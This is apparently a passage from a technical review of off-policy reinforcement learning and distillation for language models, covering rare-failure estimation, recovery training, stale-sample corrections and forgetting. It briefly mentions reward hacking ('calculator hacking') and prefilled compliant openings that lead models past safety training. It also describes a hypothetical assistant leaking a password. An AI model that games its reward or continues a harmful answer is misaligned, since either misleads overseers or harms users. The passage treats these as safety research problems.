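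The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of the output without needing to find an input that produces it. The most developed version records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into more than four billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the output. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking the value required for the output, the method will estimate a probability of 1 in 100 million, even when the two values always occur together and the true probability is 1 in 10,000.

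Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. They also point out that developers who have never seen an example of a bad output could still train a model to lower its estimated probability.

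A safety problem is rarely a single token, and real requests aren't random strings of independent tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces another method based on activations, but its experiments still concern single tokens in the same range of probabilities. The estimates also apply only to the chosen input distribution, so they don't measure the risk from someone who deliberately sends a rare input to make the model misbehave.

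In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast rare behaviour across a whole deployment. They estimate the probability that each test request will lead to a bad response, then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 requests, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of ten million requests would have a 10% chance of a bad response. They reported that their forecasts were useful for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

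Such a forecast assumes that the pattern continues and that the test resembles actual use. The second assumption failed in OpenAI's replay tests, described earlier. They greatly underestimated calculator hacking, apparently because the test software differed from the live product. Extrapolating more carefully from the same tests wouldn't have removed that difference.

### Training a model to recover from a bad start

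A model that nearly always refuses dangerous requests rarely generates samples in which it starts to comply, so training on its own samples can't teach it much about how to recover once it has. In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of a response. If an attacker supplies a compliant opening, or gets the model to produce one, the model may continue to comply.

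Researchers have trained language models on responses that start badly and then recover. Each example combines a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. If a model starts such an answer only once in 100,000 attempts, its own samples will rarely include one, but developers can write as many examples as they like. The same idea is used in driving, where developers add training data in which the car has been moved off its path.

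The training made models more resistant to several common attacks, but it can't be relied on to stop all of them. Developers still choose the harmful openings used in training, so a model that has learned to stop after a few dozen harmful tokens may not stop after several hundred, or notice when a long series of harmless-looking steps adds up to something dangerous.

### Failures that nobody can generate or describe

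People may leave an event out of training because they believe it can't happen. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that some disasters surprise people even when the world hasn't changed, because people had misjudged both how likely and how bad they were. In their mathematical model, more experience brings a learner's estimates closer to the world as people perceive it, but a gap remains between that world and the real one. If the coding assistant's developers build a simulator in which the connection never drops, more simulated sessions will only lower the assistant's estimate of how likely a drop is.

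In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) apply the claim to AI agents, which they say may misperceive rare losses as impossible. Lee and colleagues' argument is theoretical and concerns human perception, so it is weak evidence about trained agents. But an agent can make this mistake without human biases, because if its log contains no connection drops, their observed frequency is zero.

None of the methods in this section can correct a zero estimate for an unseen event without outside help. Importance weights can't make up for an event the simulator never produces. Prioritised replay and the fear model need the event to have happened at least once. The failure predictor needs weaker agents that failed in a similar way, and recovery training needs someone to write the bad opening. Activation extrapolation comes closest because it needs no example, but it needs an exact test for whether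 an output is bad.

Random testing needs no theory about what causes failures. But if 10,000 sessions pass without a failure, the developers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. An assistant that handles a million sessions a day could then fail about 300 times a day. This limit covers only failures that the testers would recognise. If the assistant solved the user's problem but copied a password into a public file, and nobody checked for that, the log would record a success.

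## Stale samples in language-model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a test or another model scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Although the model learns from its own answers, this training is rarely fully on-policy, because the answers nearly always come from a slightly different policy than the one being updated. The difference can be enough to ruin the model.

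### Two sources of mismatch

Training systems usually run two copies of the model, one in an inference engine such as vLLM, which generates the answers, and one in a trainer, which computes the updates.

The engine that generates answers may be using an out-of-date copy of the model. In synchronous training, the trainer waits for the engine to finish the whole batch, and chips sit idle because a few answers are much longer than the rest. In asynchronous training, the engine keeps generating while the trainer keeps updating the model, so the trainer learns from answers generated with older weights. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained a model on long tasks with tools and let the answers lag by up to two updates. With their own stabilising method, the model matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

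The engine also has its own low-level code and often rounds numbers more coarsely, so it gives tokens slightly different probabilities even when the weights are identical. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured this gap for a quantised engine, one that stores its weights as 8-bit numbers. The gap was about 0.02 in log-probability per token, or roughly a 2% difference in probability. Over a long answer it added up to 8.9, so the two copies' probabilities for the whole answer differed by a factor of about 7,000.

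Unlikely tokens tend to have the largest relative errors. In *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) model the typical relative error for a token of probability q as proportional to √((1 − q)/q). By that formula, the error is about 100 times larger for a token of probability 0.0001 than for one of probability 0.5.

### The policy gradient and its ratios

For a language model, the state is the prompt x plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. If the current policy π wrote the answer y, the policy gradient is

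E_π[ A(x,y) · Σ ∇log π(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

where the sum runs over the tokens. The gradient ∇log π, known as the score, is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make that token more likely. The advantage A measures how much better the answer did than expected. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, estimates it by comparing answers to the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

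If the coding assistant writes eight patches for a bug and two pass the tests, those two each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58.

When an older policy μ wrote the answers, the exact correction multiplies each answer's term by the sequence ratio,

w = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T, where w_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / μ(y_t | x, y_<t)

The sequence ratio is the importance weight of a whole episode, and its variance can grow exponentially with length. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio is about 21,000. Most systems therefore multiply each token's score by that token's own ratio, w_t.

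A token ratio corrects for the choice of that token but not for how often the new policy would have reached that point in the answer. In the terms used earlier, it corrects action shift and ignores state shift. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, prove that the resulting error in the gradient is at most

|A| · (e^D − 1) · Σ‖∇log π(y_t | x, y_<t)‖, where D = Σ|log w_t|

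If the probabilities of 1,000 tokens each change by 0.1%, D is 1 and the middle factor is 1.7. If they each change by 1%, D is 10 and the factor is about 22,000. These are worst cases, because increases and decreases both add to D, although in practice they partly cancel. They still show why token ratios are a good approximation only while the two policies are very close.

### What clipping leaves uncorrected

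PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far an update can exploit any one token. GRPO uses the same objective for each token:

min( w_t · A, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip restricts the ratio to the given range and ε is often 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the token is more than 20% likelier than it was under the old policy. For a token with a negative advantage, it becomes zero once the token is more than 20% less likely. Clipping does nothing about a token with a negative advantage that has become *more* likely. If its ratio is 5, the trainer pushes it down five times as hard, so some systems add an upper limit, such as 3.

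The effect of clipping depends on which old policy the ratio uses. Some implementations use the trainer's policy from just before the batch instead of the policy that generated the answers. The ratio then starts at 1 for every batch, even if the answers are dozens of updates old, so clipping limits only the policy's movement within that batch. If the trainer makes a single update per batch, the ratio is still 1 when that update is computed, so clipping has no effect.

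If the trainer recomputed the old probabilities with its own arithmetic, the ratio would not reflect the numerical difference between the trainer and the engine, even with the engine's old weights as the reference. That difference can cause a subtler error.

### Drift and score centering

Suppose the assistant has already located a bug, so that editing and asking are equally likely to succeed, and both have an advantage of 1. Neither should become more likely than it was. Suppose also that the trainer gives editing a probability of 0.8, while the engine gives it 0.9. Measured by its effect on the network's preference for editing, the score is 0.2 for an edit and −0.8 for a question. Averaged over the engine's choices, that is

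0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.10

so the update makes editing more likely although nothing favours it. If the actual choices had come from the trainer's own probabilities, the average would have been zero. With an advantage of −1, the update would make editing less likely, again for no reason. This component of the update is called drift. It pulls the trainer towards the engine wherever an answer is going well and pushes it away wherever an answer is going badly.

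Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin proposed in 2026, subtracts the engine's average score (0.10 in this case) from the score of every token. Importance weights would also remove the drift here, because they restore the trainer's probabilities, but systems cap them in practice. If the engine generated a question only 5% of the time, a question would need a weight of 4. A cap of 2 would only reduce the drift from 0.15 to 0.08.

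Li, Zhou and Lan compared these corrections on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Each run lasted 40 updates. The quantised engine received new weights after each one, while the stale engine kept its original weights. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Correction | Quantised engine | Stale engine | Both |
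|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Both corrections | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

The model scored 8.2% before training and 46.5% after on-policy training. Uncorrected training on stale answers left it below its starting score. Score centering repaired the numerical gap but not the staleness, and with a stale engine, even the two corrections together left a large shortfall. The test had only 64 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little.

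PPO clipping that used the trainer's policy before each batch as its reference scored 26.2% with the quantised engine and 0.0% with the stale one. These runs made four updates per batch, so they are not directly comparable with the others. In contrast, Marek and Ryabinin had found that PPO survived staleness but failed under quantisation. Li, Zhou and Lan attribute the difference to the choice of reference policy. Their own method, which clips against the engine's old weights, supports this explanation, but they did not run plain PPO with that reference in this comparison.

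### How staleness feeds on itself

A numerical gap stays about the same size during training. Staleness grows, and the trainer's own updates make it grow.

Suppose the stale engine responds with a question 10% of the time in a situation where asking usually fails, and training has already reduced the current policy's rate to 0.1%. If the current policy generated the samples, few would contain questions, and the push against asking would fade. With samples from the stale engine and no importance weight, the trainer receives nearly the same push at every update and keeps moving the policy away from asking. An importance weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 makes the push fade as it should. Score centering can't do this, because it removes only the average score and leaves each token's own push at full strength.

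Li, Zhou and Lan describe the process with a simple equation. Let Δ be the total change in the trainer's weights since the engine last received a copy, η the learning rate, g the on-policy gradient and b the bias that remains after correction. Then

Δ_new = Δ + η(g + b), where b ≈ −MΔ

The bias is proportional to Δ, and in some directions the matrix M makes the bias point the same way as Δ, so each update enlarges the next one's error. If the error grew by 10% per update, it would be about 45 times as large after 40 updates. Sending the engine new weights every eight updates would reset Δ to zero each time, limiting the error's growth at that rate to a factor of about two.

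Their measurements fit this account. With score centering, the remaining bias grew steadily with the size of Δ, and after 20 updates tokens with negative advantages had moved much further from the old policy than those with positive ones. With importance weights, the two groups moved equally far, and the bias stayed within the gradient's ordinary noise.

### Learning rate and synchronisation interval

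If stability depends on how far the trainer moves between synchronisations (when the engine receives new weights), the number of updates alone can't determine stability. A trainer with a tenth of the learning rate can make about ten times as many updates before moving as far.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested this by training Llama-3.2 models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They used ordinary GRPO, with no extra correction for staleness, and varied both the synchronisation interval and the learning rate. The table shows the number of updates before the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

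| Updates between synchronisations | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs are stable when the product of the interval and the learning rate stays below a roughly constant threshold, so doubling the interval roughly halves the largest safe learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, the interval did not affect the timing. They collapsed when the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

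At an interval of 32, reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 320 but did not prevent it. A developer who stopped at update 200 would have seen the model improving and concluded that the lower rate had solved the problem. At a slightly lower rate, 8 × 10⁻⁸, the model did not collapse during a run of about 1,400 updates.

They also checked whether how closely successive gradients pointed in the same direction could give early warning of a collapse. In runs near the boundary, this measure looked the same as in stable runs until shortly before the collapse.

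The collapse times are neat partly because Song and colleagues dated each collapse by the first synchronised copy of the model that performed badly. With an interval of 32, they could not distinguish a collapse at update 5 from one at update 30. They also ran each setting only once in the main comparison, although two further runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at an interval of 32 gave the same times. On Qwen3-8B, which they tested only at an interval of 16, collapse time was again inversely proportional to the learning rate, but the constant was twice as large. The relationship may hold for other models, but the safe values have to be measured again for each one.

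### When importance weights stop working

Importance weights break the feedback loop only while they remain reasonably equal. Li, Zhou and Lan tracked the effective sample size of the token ratios, as a fraction of the batch, on the larger Qwen3-1.7B. With a stale engine, this fraction fell below one half at update 11, and the model began to diverge from models trained on-policy at the same update. By update 30, its divergence was 152 times that between two independent on-policy runs. Its accuracy fell from 33.4% at the start of training to 0.5% at the end.

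Half is a useful threshold for deciding when to refresh the engine, but this rule of thumb comes from one model on one task. The run crossed the threshold early because a few tokens had very large ratios. If the log-ratios had followed a normal distribution with the same mean, it would have crossed at update 14.

Huang and colleagues saw the same order of events on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, using whole-answer ratios capped at 8 and answers up to ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed first, then the policy moved abruptly and accuracy fell. To counter this, they multiply the learning rate by the square root of the ratio between the current effective sample size and its value in on-policy training. If the effective sample size falls from 90% of the batch to 10%, the learning rate falls to a third.

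Li, Zhou and Lan instead send the engine new weights whenever the fraction drops below one half. Their full method splits each token ratio into a part due to staleness, which it clips, and a part due to numerics, which it centres. On Qwen3-1.7B, it reached 51.9%, against 57.6% for on-policy training, and synchronised only once in each 40-update run. Capped importance weights with the same synchronisation rule averaged 36.6%, because one of the three runs collapsed. On Qwen3-0.6B, the new method did no better than importance weights with centring.

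The most worrying runs used the new method without synchronising. Two of the three fell below their starting accuracy, yet their measured distance from on-policy training looked normal. The researchers had measured that distance on text from the original model, and these models had shifted towards tokens that the original almost never wrote. Because of this coverage problem, reweighting stale answers cannot show what the model does in places the old policy never reached, so monitoring has to include fresh answers from the trainer's current weights.

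### Are the ratios necessary?

Several researchers have questioned whether language-model training needs importance ratios. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the ratio's two uses in GRPO. The ratio multiplies each token's gradient to correct for the old policy, and it determines when clipping removes that gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown with two updates per batch, removing one use at a time. Training went nearly as well without the multiplier but became unstable without clipping.

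They conclude that stability comes from the trust region, the limit on how far the policy can move, and not from the correction. But with two updates per batch, the second update used answers only one update old, so there was little to correct. Li, Zhou and Lan's uncorrected model learned from answers up to 39 updates old. The two results are compatible if the correction matters more when answers are older.

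More surprisingly, GRPO also collapsed when Zhang and colleagues made only one update per batch, which is as close to on-policy as GRPO gets. The model improved at first but failed later in an 800-update run. They blame the missing trust region, since clipping never takes effect in this setting. Their replacement excludes answers whose tokens have an average probability above about 86% under the current policy, because even a small change to the probability of a near-certain token requires a large change in the policy. By their formula, the same small change produces a KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two policies, at least 25 times higher at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. The rule doesn't use old probabilities, and training with it took about 18% less time and remained stable in the one-update setting. The collapse is also a reason for caution about 40-update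 experiments that treat on-policy training as the ideal.

Cao and colleagues ask when an off-policy update leaves the best policy unchanged, which is a minimum requirement for learning that policy. They prove that an update that gives each answer a single weight can do this in only two ways. It can use the sequence ratio, which has enormous variance, or it can penalise departures from a reference policy, π_ref, and subtract the right baseline.

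A small example shows why the penalty works. Suppose there are two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, that the reference policy finds equally likely. Let the learner maximise its average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, with β = 0.5. The best policy then chooses the first answer with a probability of 0.881. The penalised return of each answer is

r − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

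which is 1 − 0.283 = 0.717 for the first answer and 0 + 0.717 = 0.717 for the second. Every answer has the same penalised return, so subtracting the group's average leaves an advantage of zero, whichever policy wrote the answers. With plain rewards, the two answers would still have different advantages, and training on off-policy answers could move the model away from the best policy.

The result guarantees only that a learner at the best policy will stay there, not that stale data will lead it there. The "best" policy is also a compromise between reward and closeness to the reference. Many current systems, including those of Huang and Zhang, leave out the penalty for moving away from the reference because it restricts how much a model can learn. The theorem also does not apply to methods that give each token its own ratio, as GRPO does, because they fall outside the class of updates that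 Cao and colleagues analyse.

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, study objectives that never multiply by a ratio. For each answer, the learner maximises

A · log π(y|x) − (β/2) · ( log( π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) )²

The old policy's probability still appears, but only in a penalty for moving away from it. The push on an answer is proportional to A − β log(π/μ), so it shrinks to zero as the log-ratio approaches A/β. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the learner settles at a point where

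log ρ + τρ = A/β

Here ρ is the new probability divided by the old one, and τ depends on how the advantages are centred. An answer with an advantage of 5β becomes e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely if τ is 0, but only 3.7 times as likely if τ is 1.

Sakhi and colleagues call the second outcome pessimistic because the learner doesn't assign high probability to a few answers that happened to score well in a small sample. They get this effect by adding β to every advantage after subtracting the group mean. In on-policy learning, such a shift changes only the noise, but here it changes the policy that training moves toward. Cao and colleagues also find that shifting the baseline produces pessimism, and they use it to weaken the coverage requirement from all policies to a single policy.

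These papers differ on the multiplier but agree that an answer's effect on the update has to weaken as the policy moves away from the one that produced the answer, or from a fixed reference. Importance weights do this for answers that have become less likely, clipping does it abruptly, and the penalties do it gradually. The uncorrected update has no such limit, which explains why it did so badly on very stale data. For data one or two updates old, whichever limit takes the least compute may be enough.

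### Keeping samples fresh

An answer can become stale while the engine is generating it or while it waits for the trainer. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measure these two sources of staleness separately in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*. If the trainer makes four updates while the engine generates an answer with its original weights, and three more while the finished answer waits, the answer is seven updates old. Some engines load new weights partway through an answer, so its later tokens come from newer weights than its earlier ones. The system then has to record each token's probability as the engine generates it, because no single old policy produced the whole answer.

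On Qwen3-8B, accepting older answers slowed early learning, most noticeably when answers could be up to eight updates old. The time answers spent waiting to be used was the easier part of their age to reduce. When the engine produced answers faster than the trainer could use them, the backlog grew and the answers in it got older, with no gain in training speed. The researchers therefore discard some finished answers when the backlog exceeds a target size. This matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47% less GPU time.

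Discarding the oldest answers could skew the training data. Hard problems tend to need long answers, which take longer to write, so an age limit would remove a larger share of their answers. The method therefore gives less weight to the time spent writing an answer if the updated model still assigns a similar probability to its early part.

### Masking stale tokens and answers

Large-scale systems often leave unreliable samples out of the update altogether, which is called masking. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight model, masks an answer if it both has a negative advantage and has an average token ratio showing that the policies have moved too far apart. The average is a geometric mean, which keeps the threshold comparable for short and long answers. If each token in a 1,000-token answer has become 5% less likely, the geometric mean changes by 5%, while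 the sequence ratio changes by a factor of about 2 × 10²².

Masking only the bad answers makes sense given the feedback loop. Training on a good answer is partly self-limiting, because the push toward a token shrinks as its probability approaches 1. The push against a bad token doesn't shrink as the token becomes rare, so a stale engine that keeps producing the same mistakes can change the policy a lot.

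Other systems apply limits to single tokens. LlamaRL and AReaL, two large asynchronous systems, cap the ratios. A method called IcePop masks any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range, and M2PO masks the tokens with the largest changes until the batch average is acceptable. Zhao and colleagues argue that a fixed limit is wrong in two ways. Where the model is unsure what to write next, ratios naturally vary more, so the limit removes useful tokens. Where the model is confident, a large ratio is more likely to be a numerical error on a rare token. Their method, ENTR, keeps a token if

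|log w_t| ≤ √( τ(H + ε) )

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of the model's uncertainty, τ sets the overall strictness and ε is a small constant.

They compared the methods using a 30-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with tools.

| Training | Search tasks | Mathematics with tools |
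|---|---|---|
| Synchronous GRPO | 38.6% | 96.1% |
| Asynchronous GRPO | 28.9% | 60.7% |
| Asynchronous with IcePop | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| Asynchronous with M2PO | 33.7% | 95.3% |
| Asynchronous with ENTR | 37.3% | 95.7% |

Masking recovered most of what asynchronous training had lost, but the results depended heavily on the choice of rule. These models are much larger than those in the Countdown experiments, so the results are more relevant to practice, though the winning method's developers made the comparison themselves.

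Developers can also remove some of the mismatch before it reaches the update. Li, Zhou and Lan list several repairs. The developers of MiniMax-M1 computed the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, and other researchers switched training from one 16-bit format to another with finer rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network, the trainer can reuse the engine's selection of parts so that both copies run the same computation. The engine should also pass the trainer its exact tokens instead of plain text, because splitting the text again can produce different tokens, and the trainer would be scoring tokens that the engine never generated.

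## Training a language model on text it did not write

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to predict, token by token, answers that people or another model wrote. The coding assistant's developers might collect 10,000 bug fixes from experienced engineers and train the assistant to reproduce them. This is off-policy imitation, with the engineers as the behaviour policy μ and the assistant as the target policy π. An engineer's fix may contain steps that the assistant would almost never take, which is less likely with stale answers because they come from an earlier version of the same model.

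### Who writes the prefixes

Fine-tuning minimises

L_SFT = −E_{y∼μ} [ Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

During training, every prefix y_<t, the part of the answer before the next token, comes from an engineer. In use, the assistant continues its own text, so one departure from what an engineer would write can lead to unfamiliar prefixes and further errors.

On-policy distillation adapts DAgger, in which an expert labels the states the learner reaches. The student writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, computes its own next-token probabilities π_T at every point in that answer. The student then minimises

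L_OPD = E_{y∼π} [ Σ KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(·|x, y_<t) ) ]

Computing this exactly takes the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Many systems use only the token the student wrote and give it the advantage

A_t = log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the advantage is −5.3. If the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is 0.69. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) shows that this works because, at a given prefix, the average of these one-token updates is the exact gradient of the KL divergence. The one-token updates are noisy, though, and *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) warns that they can make a student's answers less varied too early in training.

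Distillation gives feedback on every token, whereas a test suite gives one result for the whole answer. But the student has to generate new text throughout training, and the developers need access to the teacher's probabilities. The usual update treats the student's text as fixed, so it reduces disagreement at the prefixes the student reached but doesn't steer the student towards prefixes where the two models would agree.

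### The direction of the KL divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric. Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices and reverse KL over the student's:

forward: Σ π_T(v) · log( π_T(v)/π(v) )

reverse: Σ π(v) · log( π(v)/π_T(v) )

where v runs over the possible next tokens. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text minimises forward KL, apart from a constant, and L_OPD uses reverse KL. The table compares two students with a teacher that edits and asks about equally often and almost never deletes the file.

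| Policy | Edit | Ask | Delete | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Narrow student | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Broad student | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student, which covers everything the teacher does but deletes the file a fifth of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student, which never does anything the teacher would avoid but has nearly stopped asking questions.

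The gradients also differ. With forward KL, the push on an action is the difference between the two probabilities, so the narrow student gets a push of 0.489 towards asking. With reverse KL, the student's own probability multiplies the push, so it is only about 0.045. A student trained with reverse KL will therefore be slow to recover a useful action it has almost stopped taking.

Developers can choose the KL direction separately from which model writes the training text, although they usually pair forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested all four combinations by distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.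 Forward KL scored 71–73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and usually did better on the student's text.

Students that trained on their own text had 10–15% higher accuracy on a harder version of the arithmetic task. They could also avoid copying a teacher's habits. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly kept answering in English, while students trained with the other combinations of loss and text switched almost completely to Spanish.

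The teachers' answers averaged only 94–135 tokens, which gives errors few chances to compound. On mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, training on the student's own text with reverse KL worked best, but the researchers ran each setting only once.

### Forgetting earlier abilities

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at tasks it could already do, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Two papers from 2025 found that supervised fine-tuning causes far more forgetting than reinforcement learning does.

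Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For fine-tuning on mathematics and chemistry, they used correct answers from stronger models. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new skill and keeping older ones. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged as the new skill improved, while fine-tuning reached the same skill only by losing older ones. On the chemistry task, fine-tuned models with 14 billion parameters faced the same trade-off as those with 3 billion.

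*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) used four Llama and Qwen models and three tasks: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions and Countdown. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers for fine-tuning. The table shows percentage-point changes for the two larger models, where a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and task | Fine-tuning: gain on task | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
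|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Fine-tuning improved instruction following more, but it caused larger losses in every row. Some of these losses may be easy to reverse. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that part of the measured forgetting is a recoverable loss of alignment with a task rather than a loss of knowledge.

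Later studies mostly agree. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot models trained on one task after another forgot little with reinforcement learning but more with supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions taught the task faster but disrupted more of the model's internal circuits. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model learning from its deployment forgets less with on-policy distillation than with off-policy distillation. The next section covers learning from deployment.

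Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a clear exception in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence. They measured its accuracy on each task immediately after learning it, then compared the average across the five tasks with the average at the end of training.

| Method | Just after each task | At the end |
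|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

GRPO lost 11 points, which is about half as much as fine-tuning lost but still serious. Luo and colleagues suggest that earlier tests used data old enough for the models to have seen something similar, which would make those skills easier to keep.

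### On-policy data or smaller changes?

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from its starting policy, and that on-policy learning tends to move it less. Suppose the coding assistant fixes a certain bug by adding a check 30% of the time and by rewriting the function 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Keeping only its successes gives a policy that adds the check 75% of the time and rewrites the function 25% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.92, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. Copying an engineer who always rewrites the function would also give a policy that always succeeds, but its divergence would be 2.30.

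"RL's Razor" proves that an idealised policy gradient converges to the successful policy closest to its starting policy, though neural networks don't generally satisfy the proof's conditions. The paper's best evidence comes from a small image classifier trained to label digits as odd or even, where any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. The KL divergence from the starting policy, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Fine-tuning on correct labels calculated to move the classifier least caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so on-policy data wasn't necessary, at least in this case.

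The relationship is weaker in language models, where KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their smaller models, which is equivalent to explaining about 27%. They also tested fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers from before training. In theory this should have worked well, because those answers come from the closest successful policy. But after learning general knowledge this way, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks and had a KL divergence of 39.3, compared with 0.3 points and 4.1 for GRPO. Training had therefore moved the model far from the distribution its data came from, perhaps because it learned a few sampled answers too closely.

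Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. GRPO also caused little forgetting without its KL penalty in nearly every test, and so did a simpler algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimate. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main reason forgetting was low.

They also present a simulation in which reverse KL preserves old behaviour better than forward KL. But *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the target for reverse KL includes both the old and new behaviour, while the target for forward KL includes only the new. The simulation therefore can't show that the KL direction alone makes the difference.

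Piskorz and colleagues' experiment challenges the emphasis on on-policy data more directly because it varied who wrote the text and kept the rest of the training the same. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points, whoever wrote the text. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, they fell by 11–14 points. With forward KL, accuracy on the new task was almost as high at the lower rate as at the higher one.

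The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement, since Chen and colleagues trained their smaller models at 10⁻⁴. It can't easily explain all of it, because their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models still forgot a great deal after fine-tuning at only 5 × 10⁻⁶. When they lowered the rate for a small model, it forgot less but also learned less. The two studies also used different teachers and amounts of training, and nobody has yet tested which difference matters.

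Taken together, these results suggest that on-policy data is one effective way to limit how much a model changes, but neither the only way nor a guarantee. The change that matters is also the change on *old* tasks, which a measurement on the new task can miss. Luo and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward on an old task changes by at most

√( H · KL_old / 2 )

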